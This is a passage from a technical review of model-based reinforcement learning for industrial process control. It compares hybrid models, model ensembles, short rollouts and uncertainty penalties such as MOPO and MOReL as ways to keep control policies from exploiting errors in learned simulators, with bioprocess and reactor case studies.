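Underestimating the reaction rate can instead cause the reactor to exceed its temperature limit. With a clean coil and a learned rate constant 10% too low, the hybrid predicts that coolant at 301.6 K will hold the reactor at 325.3 K. At that setting the real reactor would settle near 327.7 K, above the 327 K limit.

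### More accurate predictions

There is fairly good evidence that hybrid models predict better than purely data-driven ones. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, describes a model of antibody production in hamster cells that combined neural networks with mass balances. Researchers trained it on runs that yielded less than 580 mg of antibody per litre and tested it on higher-yielding runs. Its error rose by 5–10%, compared with 50–80% for a purely data-driven model. The data-driven model used partial least squares, a linear method, so some of the hybrid's advantage may come from the neural networks rather than the mass balances.

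A learned term in a hybrid model can still be inaccurate where data are scarce. *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025) replaced one term in a predator–prey model with a small network. The fitted model violated a known property of the system, that a certain quantity never increases as the two populations approach equilibrium. Imposing this property during training made the model more accurate, especially beyond the training data. The researchers concede that people would rarely know such a property without knowing the equations.

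More data may not remove an error either. Choy and Xie (2026), in *Bias-Aware Adjoint Calibration and Optimal Control of Stochastic Multiscale Bioprocess Digital Twins*, study models whose equations are right but whose parameters are estimated from widely spaced measurements. Fitting the parameters usually requires approximating what happens between measurements, which biases the estimates. For example, cells that grow at 10% per hour, compounded continuously, multiply by 1.49 in four hours. If the fitting formula assumes straight-line growth over each four-hour interval, it gives a rate of 12.3% per hour, however many batches the engineer records. A simulator that also takes straight four-hour steps would still predict the right growth, but one that takes much finer steps would overpredict it by about 10% every four hours. Choy and Xie correct the largest part of this bias and include the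 remaining uncertainty in the policy's objective.

### Citrate from eight to 400 batches

Biomanufacturing offers the most detailed tests of policies trained on hybrids, because companies often have only a handful of batches to learn from. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Dynamic Bayesian Network Hybrid Models of Biomanufacturing Processes*, studied a yeast that turns oil into citrate over 140 hours. The policy sets the rate at which oil enters the vessel. The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others from one time step to the next, with a probability distribution for each influence:

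$$s_{t+1} = \mu^s_{t+1} + B^s_t\,(s_t-\mu^s_t) + B^a_t\,(a_t-\mu^a_t) + e_{t+1}$$

Here $s$ contains the cell mass, citrate, oil, nitrogen and volume, $a$ is the feed rate, and $\mu^s$ and $\mu^a$ are their averages. The matrices $B^s$ and $B^a$ contain the strengths of the influences, and $e$ is random variation. Knowledge of the process determines which variables influence which, and the strengths are estimated from data.

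This hybrid is less constrained by physics than the reactor model above, because its coefficients are fitted independently and need not balance the citrate produced against the oil consumed. The method can penalize parameter values that break physical laws, but the experiment required only that no parameter exceed 10 billion.

With so few batches, many sets of parameters $w$ fit the data $\mathcal D$ about equally well. The researchers therefore chose the policy with the best average return across them:

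$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi;w)\big]$$

They tested it on a separate nonlinear simulator, which they had built from kinetic equations and eight laboratory batches. The same simulator supplied the training batches. The comparisons were DDPG, which learned from the batches without a process model, and a feeding policy inferred from what experts did in the laboratory. These are the average rewards at the highest noise level in that comparison:

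| Training batches | Bayesian-network policy | DDPG | Experts' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 103.4 | – | 113.5 |
| 15 | 119.8 | 17.7 | – |
| 100 | 128.9 | 31.4 | – |
| 400 | 130.4 | 37.2 | – |

Even with 3,000 batches and no process noise, DDPG reached only 119.3. The Bayesian network's structure clearly reduces the data needed, but the two methods also used different kinds of policy. The Bayesian-network policy was linear, and experts had set a permitted range for each of its 175 coefficients, which also keeps it from extreme actions. DDPG trained a neural network, which in some runs settled on the highest or lowest possible feed rate.

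In a second experiment, more relevant to exploitation, Zheng and colleagues trained a policy on a single average estimate of the parameters. With eight batches, this policy scored 95.4, compared with 103.4 for the policy that allowed for uncertainty. With 15 batches, the scores were 118.4 and 119.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions used the same physical structure, so the gain at eight batches came from the treatment of uncertainty.

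### Scheduling a cell therapy

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities of Hybrid Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Cell Therapy Manufacturing Process Control*, modelled erythroblasts, the precursors of red blood cells, which produce a substance that slows their own growth. Their hybrid model used nonlinear equations for cell density and this inhibitor, added random variation, and let the growth rate vary from batch to batch. The baseline was the same kind of mechanistic model without randomness, fitted by least squares.

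In one task, the controller could move the culture to a vessel four times larger at any three-hour mark before harvest at 30 hours. The best schedule, a single move after six hours, earns $8,594. With three training batches and high variation of both kinds, the hybrid policy earned $6,889 on average, while the least-squares model's schedules lost $2,259. With 20 batches, the hybrid policy earned $7,689 and the least-squares model's schedules earned $2,454. The difference was smaller in the other task, which was to choose when to replace the growth medium. With six or 20 batches, the hybrid policy produced 115 to 122 cells per dollar and the baseline produced 109 to 114.

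A model that overestimated growth could schedule too many moves and lose money in this way, but the study reports average profits, not the schedules that produced them. The simulated plant also used the same growth equations as both models, so the experiment tests how well each method works with limited data and random variation but provides little evidence about structural mismatch.

### Less exploitation or only better prediction?

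No study appears to have trained the same algorithm on a physical, a learned and a hybrid model of one process and then compared each policy's return in its training model with its return on a separate plant model. The difference between the two returns would directly measure the false gain. Most existing evidence shows that hybrid models predict better or need less data.

Machalek, Quah and Powell (2021), in *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model and its application*, trained a policy on a hybrid model of a simulated stirred-tank reactor. It did nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the simulated reactor. The hybrid needed 6,000 historical data points, whereas direct training took over 60,000 interactions. The small difference in performance suggests that the hybrid had few errors the policy could exploit, but it does not show that a purely learned surrogate would have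 done worse.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Koopman eNMPC* (Mayfrank, Velioglu and colleagues, 2025) also used a simulated stirred-tank reactor. Its training models were physics-informed neural networks, which are fitted with a penalty for violating known equations. Adding the physics reduced the data needed and could prevent policies from getting worse as training continued. One would expect exploitation to cause such a decline, although it can have other causes. The penalty only discourages violations, so these networks lack the exact balances of a serial hybrid.

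In the most direct comparison, *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fitted several surrogates to the same simulated electricity grid. Only one, a physics-informed network, worked well for training a policy, although gradient-boosted decision trees had also been among the two most promising surrogates on accuracy. The purely data-driven surrogates failed to extrapolate beyond their training data.

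*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives further reason not to treat prediction error as a measure of safety. In the study, researchers trained walking policies in learned simulators and tested them in a separate physics model. Across 19 simulators, ranking by prediction error one and eight steps ahead partly reversed the ranking by how well the policies walked. The tests planned in advance did not settle whether any check predicts policy quality, so this warning from robotics is not yet a general rule.

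## How do model ensembles and short rollouts limit exploitation?

A policy learns to exploit the particular errors of the model it trains in. A second model fitted to the same records will usually make different errors where the records are sparse, so a trick that raises the reward in one model often fails in the other. This is why researchers train policies on an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same task. Short rollouts end each simulation before the policy can get far from a recorded state. Researchers developed the modern versions of both techniques on simulated robots, mainly in 2018 and 2019.

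### Several networks from one set of records

Kurutach and colleagues trained every network in their ensemble on the same data and varied only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, also resampled the data for each network. They drew as many records as the dataset contained, with replacement, so each network saw about 63% of the distinct records.

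Where records are plentiful, all the networks have to fit them and make similar predictions. Elsewhere they can diverge. Suppose the cooled reactor has always run between 322 and 326 K. Five networks may agree to within a few hundredths of a kelvin at 324 K, but starting from 330 K they might predict next temperatures of 329.0, 329.5, 330.0, 330.5 and 331.0 K. If each network $b$ predicts a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$, as Chua and colleagues' networks do, the variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

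$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of networks and $\bar\mu$ is their average prediction. The first part is random variation in the process, which remains however much data the engineer collects. The second part is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 K in the example. A single network cannot replace the ensemble because its predicted variance takes arbitrary values far from the data.

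### ME-TRPO

Kurutach and colleagues combined a model ensemble with trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each round of their method, ME-TRPO, begins with 3,000 steps in the "real" environment, or 6,000 for a humanoid robot. This environment was itself a physics simulator. The program then refits all the models to the data collected so far and trains the policy on simulated episodes of 100 or 200 steps, picking a model at random to predict each step. After every five policy updates, it calculates the policy's return in each model separately. Training continues while the return improves in more than 70% of the models. Otherwise, after a short grace period, the program collects more data from the real environment.

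On six simulated robots, ME-TRPO matched the performance of algorithms that learn without a model, using about a hundredth of the data. When the researchers replaced the ensemble with a single model on a swimming robot, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell. Results improved steadily as the ensemble grew from one model to five, ten and 20, most clearly on the robots with more complex movements. Computation took from about ten hours for the swimmer to four and a half days for a four-legged robot, most of it spent fitting the models.

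Picking a new ensemble member at every step was the most reliable method across the robots. Using the mean or median prediction did not prevent exploitation, and on the half-cheetah the policy got worse late in training. An average is still a single fixed model, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Averaging can also hide a limit violation that most members predict. If four members predict 330 K and the fifth predicts 320 K, the average is 328 K, which satisfies a limit of 329 K. With a randomly chosen member at each step, the prediction would exceed the limit four times out of five.

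The 70% rule works best if the members' errors are independent. Suppose a policy change has no benefit on the plant, but each member has a 50% chance of predicting a gain. With a single model, the rule would accept the change half the time. With five members, at least four would have to predict a gain, which happens 19% of the time. With 20 members, the chance of acceptance falls to 2%. If all the members share the same error, the chance stays at 50% however many there are.

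Stopping policy training based on the true return in the real environment worked less well than using the ensemble rule. It ended training too early, so the policy explored less and the models learned from poorer data.

### PETS

Chua and colleagues' algorithm, PETS, uses an ensemble as the learned model for MPC, without training a policy. It first fits five networks to data from one trial of random actions. At each step, it proposes many action sequences and simulates each one from 20 copies of the current state, using a network from the ensemble to predict how each copy moves. It averages each sequence's rewards across the copies, concentrates new proposals around the best sequences, and applies the first action of the final choice. After each trial, it refits the networks to all the data collected so far.

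A simulated copy can switch networks at every step or keep the same one throughout. Keeping one reflects that the plant has a single true behaviour. If the networks differ in how strongly they predict the coolant will cool the reactor, switching between them mixes strong and weak cooling, which partly cancel. A copy that keeps one network can show what happens if cooling is weak throughout. ME-TRPO's results favoured switching, but Chua and colleagues found that such choices made only a minor difference to their planner.

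The type of model mattered more. Ensembles of networks that predict random variation did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network without a measure of uncertainty did worst. A single network that predicts variation ranked slightly above an ensemble of networks that do not, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the gain. On the half-cheetah task, PETS needed one-eighth as much data as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as much as proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm. The published learning curves show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten experiments. These curves cannot fall, so they would not reveal a temporary collapse caused by a model error.

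### Branching from recorded states

Janner and colleagues combined an ensemble with short rollouts in model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO picks a recorded state at random, simulates $k$ steps from it with the ensemble under the current policy, and stores the results. It then uses soft actor-critic to train the policy and critic on both simulated and real steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the only change from ordinary soft actor-critic is the source of the training data.

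A very short rollout says little about where the new policy would lead, because the old policy chose the starting state. A long one accumulates model error. Janner and colleagues express this trade-off in a lower bound on the plant return, which simplifies to

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_k(\pi) - \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(k\,\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $J_k$ is the return estimated with $k$-step branches, $\epsilon_\pi$ the distance between the old and new policies, and $\epsilon_m$ the model error under the new policy. In the brackets, the model-error term increases as $k$ grows, while the other one shrinks. With a little algebra, extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the bound exactly when

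$$\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best rollout length is 22 steps for a model error of 0.01 and seven for an error of 0.05. At an error of 0.1 or more, it is best not to use the model at all. A more cautious version of the bound measures model error only on the old policy's data and adds a penalty for the change of policy at every simulated step. Under this version, it is never best to use the model. The case for short rollouts therefore depends on the model staying accurate for actions that the old policy would not have taken.

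No single rollout length suits every state, because the same one-step error fades at the reactor's stable operating point but grows rapidly near the unstable one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts to that estimate. It also notes that the recorded data both determine where the model is accurate and supply the rollouts' starting states. Short rollouts therefore keep the policy near recorded conditions, but they also make it harder to find a better way of running the plant far from those conditions.

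### When the plant takes hours to respond

In a distillation column, extra reflux might raise the steam cost at once, while purity approaches its new value with a time constant of two hours. If the controller acts every five minutes, a five-step rollout covers 25 minutes. By then the rewards include the full extra steam cost for each step, but purity has made only 19% of its eventual change. A policy trained on those rewards alone would use too little reflux. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that branched rollouts greatly reduce the error in accumulated reward, but also shows that in the extreme case the best policy takes no account of future rewards.

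MBPO leaves the rest of the future to the critic. For a rollout that ends in state $s_k$, the estimated return is in effect

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k\,\hat V(s_k)$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate. If every step earns 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the full return is 100. The five simulated rewards contribute 4.9 of it and the critic 95.1. A critic that is only 2% too high adds 1.9, more than a third of everything earned in the rollout. The last state of a rollout is a particular weak point, because no simulated step starts there. Unless other rollouts or records cover similar states, nothing corrects the critic's estimate, and training can steer the policy towards states that the critic overrates.

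Short rollouts also do not remove the model's long-term errors. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance of a trip per step when the true chance is 2%. One-step rollouts contain that error too, and a critic trained on them extends it over the whole effective horizon, as a long rollout would. Cutting rollouts to a few steps therefore does not bring a controller within the safe horizon described earlier. The real transitions in MBPO's training data reduce the error, but only for conditions that the plant has visited.

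Longer time steps are one remedy. Five steps of 30 minutes would capture 71% of the purity change, although the controller would then react more slowly to disturbances. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, instead make long rollouts more accurate by tying them to a recorded trajectory:

$$s_{t+1} = \hat s_{t+1} + f(s_t,a_t) - f(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)$$

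The hats mark recorded states and actions, and $f$ is the learned model. Suppose the recorded reactor temperature went from 325.0 to 325.2 K with coolant at 300 K. The model predicts 325.1 K with coolant at 300 K and 324.4 K with coolant at 299 K. The corrected prediction for the colder coolant is 325.2 − 0.7 = 324.5 K. If the policy repeats the recorded actions, a rollout of any length reproduces the record exactly, so a constant error in the model no longer accumulates. On simulated robots, the correction reduced the amount of data that existing algorithms needed, especially on the harder tasks. But it still relies on the model for the effect of a change in action, so it would not correct a surrogate that has learned the wrong sign for the effect of reflux.

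### Members that are wrong together

An ensemble would also fail to correct the error in the reflux surrogate, because every network trained on those records would learn the same reversed slope. The networks would agree closely and all predict a gain from cutting the reflux, so the 70% rule would approve the change. Short rollouts would not help either, because the prediction is wrong from the first step.

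The error of member $b$ can be written as $c + d_b$, where $c$ is common to all members and $d_b$ varies between them. If $c$ is 2 K and the $d_b$ are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 K, the average prediction is wrong by 2 K, give or take 0.22 K with five members and 0.11 K with 20. Disagreement between members gives an uncertainty estimate of about 0.5 K in both cases. A missing second reaction, a drifting thermometer or an assumption of perfect mixing can contribute to $c$.

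The citrate study by Zheng and colleagues is consistent with this. Training across many plausible parameter sets, effectively an ensemble, helped with eight batches but made almost no difference with 15. If the ensemble compensates for scarce data, it should help less as data accumulate, while any error in the structure shared by all the parameter sets would remain.

Building ensemble members differently can make them disagree in some cases where they would otherwise share an error. If an engineer adds a physical column model to the reflux surrogates, at least one member will predict that more reflux raises purity. This only helps if the policy's training gives that prediction enough weight, and under a 70% rule the other members could still override it.

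Collecting new data is a more dependable way to limit exploitation than using ensembles or short rollouts. ME-TRPO, PETS and MBPO all repeatedly collect data from the real environment, so a policy that exploits an error soon produces measurements that contradict the model. This may explain much of their success, but it is the hardest part to copy on a plant. One ME-TRPO round collects 3,000 steps, which would take 21 hours on the cooled reactor and 125 days on the extraction column, where each step lasts an hour. The plant would also have to run the exploiting policy to reveal the error.

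### Choosing the most optimistic member

An ensemble can make exploitation worse if the search can choose among its members. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) modified MBPO to encourage exploration of promising but uncertain actions. At each simulated step, the modified version used the highest predicted reward and the next state that the critic rated highest, but this search favoured the least accurate members, whose predictions were also farthest from the average.

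The researchers then excluded members whose expected return differed too much from the mean. The table gives the average number of steps that the algorithm needed to learn to balance a simulated pendulum, over ten runs:

| Members | Most optimistic of all | Most optimistic of those near the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,850 |
| 5 | 2,775 | 2,350 |
| 10 | 5,850 | 3,300 |

The differences with three members are within the variation between runs, but the slowdown with ten is large. This is the same selection effect as with the hundred recipes, since the largest of ten independent errors is on average nearly twice the largest of three. Choosing a member at random avoids this bias, which helps explain why extra members improved ME-TRPO. MBPO itself picks members at random, but only from an "elite" subset of the better models it has trained.

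An engineer can unintentionally make the same mistake by training one policy in each of ten surrogates and keeping the one with the highest simulated return. This tends to favor the surrogate that most overestimates the return.

### Disagreement among critics in Dream-MPC

*Dream-MPC* found a small gap between predicted and actual returns in a version that simulated 15 steps ahead without an ensemble or any allowance for uncertainty, so this result provides no evidence about ensembles. In other tests, planning beyond the horizon used to train the model sometimes worsened performance.

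A separate experiment in the same 2026 paper examined an ensemble of five critics on a much harder task, a running dog with 38 control inputs. Episodes in which the critics disagreed more had much lower returns, with a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of −0.93 when the policy acted alone and −0.80 when Dream-MPC planned the actions. Disagreement was a less reliable measure of the critics' actual error, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.46 respectively, as one would expect if the critics share some of their errors. Dream-MPC's main version subtracts a penalty based on this disagreement, an approach the next section examines.

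### Repairing a model with human judgements

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use disagreement to decide which parts of a model to correct. Their method, RENEW, starts from a trained ensemble and simulates transitions from states where the members disagree most. A judge compares two simulated transitions, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the one that is physically more plausible. The training then adjusts the model so that the probability

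$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

matches these choices, where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a transition. After each round, the program recalculates the disagreement and selects new comparisons. The judge has to assess realism and not success, because someone asked for the better result might prefer the path that goes through a wall.

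On mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. The advantage was smaller on mazes of 20 by 20 cells, where the shares were 94.9% and 93.2%. But building a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match the accuracy from 1,000 recorded transitions.

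The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true rules. The researchers measured prediction error and disagreement but did not train a policy in the repaired models. Targeting also did worse than random selection on two tasks with continuous states when each query compared two candidates. It did better with eight candidates per query, which meant fewer training updates for the same number of labels.

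Process temperatures and concentrations are continuous too, and many process errors are subtle. An operator would probably reject a simulated vessel that becomes colder than its coolant, but could hardly tell that an equilibrium ratio is 16% too high. An operator would easily recognize the wrong reflux slope, but RENEW might never present it for review because the ensemble members agree on it.

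## Can a penalty for model uncertainty keep a policy where the model is right?

ME-TRPO, PETS and MBPO can correct a model by collecting new data, but an engineer who has only plant records cannot correct the surrogate's errors this way during training. In 2020 two research groups each proposed lowering the reward wherever the model seemed unreliable, so that a policy could gain little from predictions the data did not support.

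### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept MBPO's ensemble and short rollouts but trained the policy on a penalized reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The penalized reward is $\hat r - \lambda u$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error for a given state and action, and $\lambda$ is a weight that sets how cautious the policy is. Suppose one coolant setting has a predicted reward of 12 with an uncertainty of 3, and another has a predicted reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Without a penalty, the policy chooses the first. With a weight of 1, the scores are 9 and 9.8, so it chooses the second. The second scores higher once the weight exceeds about 0.71.

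The penalty also counteracts the selection effect in the earlier example of 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar recipes. In that example, the engineer chose an unfamiliar recipe, which was worse than any familiar one, about three times in four. Subtracting one standard deviation from each recipe's rating reduces this to about one time in four, and subtracting two reduces it to about one in 30. These figures assume that the engineer knows the standard deviations exactly.

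### The guarantee behind MOPO

Yu and colleagues proved that the penalized return never exceeds the return on the plant if the estimate $u$ is at least as large as the model's actual error for every state and action. The proof also requires the engineer to know how strongly an error in the next state can affect future rewards, because this determines the weight. If $u$ is an upper bound on the difference between any outcome's probability under the model and under the plant, and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the weight is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

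It follows that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, for every other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of the uncertainty that $\pi$ meets in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then lowers its score by the same amount again.

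If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the weight is 9 and no policy can earn more than 10. If the plant's existing operation has an uncertainty of 0.01 at every step, the learned policy's return can be at most 1.8 lower than that of existing operation. For an unfamiliar policy with an uncertainty of 0.1 at every step, the deduction is 18, which exceeds the maximum return, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also allows the reversed rankings that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows to be practically unavoidable, but it rules out a penalized return higher than the return the policy earns on the plant.

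The assumptions are hard to meet on a plant. If the plant and the model are both deterministic, any discrepancy between them makes this measure of error equal to 1. Yu and colleagues also give a version that measures error as a distance between states, but it needs a smooth value function, which isn't possible with a purity threshold.

Their program does not calculate a true upper limit on the error either. It uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. Because the predicted standard deviation includes random variation, the penalty can also steer a policy away from a noisy condition in which the plant has often operated.

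In one set of experiments, the penalty mattered most when the task required new behaviour. A simulated runner had to use records of ordinary running to learn to jump. Its average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, although the results without it varied enormously. On another task, which used varied records of the same runner and kept the original goal, the average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it.

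MOPO had more trouble with narrow data. On records of a hopping robot that combined expert and mediocre behaviour, it scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56, and imitating the records scored 112. MOPO also did less well on several sets of records from a single half-trained policy. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these sets vary too little for a model to generalize, a weakness that many plant records share.

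### Ending the simulation in unknown territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) treats a combination of state and action as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Any other combination sends the simulation to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns $-\kappa$. If $\kappa$ equals the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$, HALT is as bad as the worst possible operation.

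If simulated episodes start from the same conditions as real ones, every policy then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J_p(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $\hat J_p$ is the return in this pessimistic model. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the plant's return can be at most 1.8 lower than predicted, on a scale from −10 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible shortfall is 198 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the guarantee is almost worthless over long horizons unless the model is far more accurate.

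A further result limits the profit that this caution can cost. If the model is exact in the known region and training finds the best policy there, that policy falls short of the best policy on the plant by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the plant's best policy first takes an unknown action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.1 if this happens after 50 steps but 11.8 if it happens after five. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method restricted to the same records could do much better.

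In practice, they trained four networks and treated a combination as known if no two predictions differed by more than a threshold. In the earlier example of a reactor at 330 K, the networks' predictions spanned 2 K, so a threshold of 0.5 K would end the simulation there. MOPO would allow a start-up to pass briefly through such a region if the later rewards outweighed the penalty.

With MOReL's boundary, performance improved steadily and the predicted return never substantially exceeded the real one, whereas without it, policies for several simulated robots got worse after a few hundred updates. MOReL's average score across 12 standard datasets was 64, compared with 37 for MOPO. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that MOReL's released code has no HALT state and uses a very different penalty from the published one, so these scores are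 not an exact test of the published algorithm.

The later paper *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends simulations in unknown regions, but with a reward of zero from then on. This would work poorly for the cooled reactor, where every deviation from the target earns a negative reward. A policy could avoid further negative rewards by entering the unknown region, just as it could by crashing the simulator.

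### When the model is confidently wrong

Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate being large where the model is wrong. If the first example had a third coolant setting with a predicted reward of 13, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a true reward of only 6, that setting would have the highest score, 12.9, at a weight of 1. A larger weight would increase its lead because it has the lowest uncertainty. At a weight of 10, the three settings would score −18, 8 and 12.

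The ensemble members of the reflux surrogate agree on the wrong slope, so MOReL would treat the region as known. MOPO's guarantee would not apply, because the estimated uncertainty is far smaller than the actual error.

### Lutein from 32 batches

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) is the most complete process study of such penalties. Its test case is a simulated culture of microalgae that produce lutein, a yellow pigment. A batch lasts six days, and the controller sets the nitrate feed and light intensity once a day. The objective mainly rewards the final amount of lutein, with small deductions for leftover nitrate and for changing the controls. Three limits apply throughout: a maximum biomass of 2.6 grams per litre, a minimum nitrate concentration, and a maximum ratio of lutein to biomass.

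The training data came from 32 simulated batches with feed and light schedules spread evenly over the permitted range. Running them one after another in a real vessel would take 192 days. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to each of the three concentrations. When they left out each batch in turn and predicted it from its starting state and schedule, the average errors were 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for lutein.

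During training, each simulated step draws the next state from the Gaussian processes and adds it to their data for the rest of that rollout. Each rollout therefore follows one consistent version of the plant, as in PETS when a simulated copy keeps the same network. The policy is a recurrent neural network trained with proximal policy optimization on the reward

$$\varphi = R - \sum_i \zeta_i\,\sigma_i^2 - \kappa\,\big\|\max\big(0,\; g(x)+\varepsilon\big)\big\|$$

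where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\sigma_i^2$ the model's variance for concentration $i$. The last term penalizes violations: $g(x)$ is the amount by which the state exceeds each limit, negative when it is inside, and $\varepsilon$ is a constraint margin.

Each weight $\zeta_i$ is 300 divided by the variance of concentration $i$ in the data. If the model's standard deviation for each of the three concentrations is 2% of that concentration's standard deviation in the data, the penalty is 0.36 per step. At 10%, it is 9 per step, more than half of the final policy's total reward for a batch.

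### Turning variance into a constraint margin

The same variance sets the margins. Mowbray and colleagues allow a 0.1% probability that a batch breaks any limit and divide it equally among the three, giving each a probability $\iota$ of about 0.033%. The margin for limit $j$ is

$$\varepsilon_j = \xi_j\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\;\sigma_{g_j}$$

where $\sigma_{g_j}$ is the standard deviation of the constrained quantity and $\xi_j$ a multiplier between 0 and 1. The square root comes from the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. This generality makes it very cautious: the square root is about 55, whereas 3.4 standard deviations would be enough for a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of biomass were 0.02 grams per litre, the full margin would be 1.1 grams below the 2.6-gram limit, compared with 0.07 grams under a normal distribution.

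The multipliers $\xi_j$ reduce this excess. The researchers chose them by Bayesian optimization, which trains a policy for each of several sets of multipliers, fits another Gaussian process to the resulting scores, and uses it to select the next set to try. The score is the return, less a small deduction for its variability, multiplied by

$$\exp\!\big(-(F-0.999)^2\big)$$

where $F$ is a cautious estimate of the share of simulated batches that stay within all limits. This factor is surprisingly lenient. At $F = 0.9$ it is still 0.99, so a policy that broke a limit in one batch out of ten could win with a return just over 1% higher. The direct penalty for violations in the training reward probably did more to prevent this. The tuning also took place entirely in the Gaussian-process model, so it could not correct an error about which that model was confident.

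### How the lutein policy performed

Mowbray and colleagues tested the policy on the original equations, with random variation in six parameters and the starting state. They compared it with two controllers that used the same equations with average parameters. Open-loop optimization calculated a complete schedule in advance, and they repeated this calculation for four starting states. Nonlinear model predictive control (NMPC) recalculated the schedule each day from the measured state. Each result covers 500 simulated batches.

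| Controller | Tested on | Average objective | Batches within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Gaussian-process model | 15.29 | 100% |
| Learned policy | simulated plant | 15.23 | 100% |
| Open-loop optimization | simulated plant | 16.61–16.68 | 5–7% |
| NMPC | simulated plant | 11.58 | 15% |

The difference between the first two rows directly measures the false gain, and it is only 0.06, or 0.4%. The researchers attribute it to either the limited number of test batches or a small model error. Model error is the more likely cause, because the objective varied between batches by only about 0.1, and chance would then rarely produce a difference above 0.02 between averages over 500 batches.

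The open-loop schedules achieved a higher objective, but they violated limits in more than nine batches out of ten. The policy's objective was about 8% lower, mainly because it kept margins from the limits. NMPC also drove the process towards the limits without a margin. Because of random variation, it then often could not find a schedule that satisfied the limits, and it fell back on one that minimized violations.

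The test was easier than a real deployment would be. The "real" process was a simulation whose parameters varied by about 5% (a standard deviation of 2.5%), and the same simulation supplied the training batches. Those batches also covered the operating range far more evenly than ordinary plant records do. Even 500 batches without a violation cannot confirm that the violation rate is at most 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a test of 500 batches would still find no violations about 5% of the time.

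Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their two baseline controllers, which both ignored uncertainty, are not the best available. They believe that learning to respond to random variation and the Gaussian process's description of uncertainty both helped, but they could not separate the two benefits. The policy's actions hardly varied from batch to batch, which suggests that the margins mattered more than the responses to measurements. A fixed schedule with the same margins might have done almost as well. The researchers also report no policy trained without the variance penalty, so we cannot tell from the study how much exploitation the penalty prevented.

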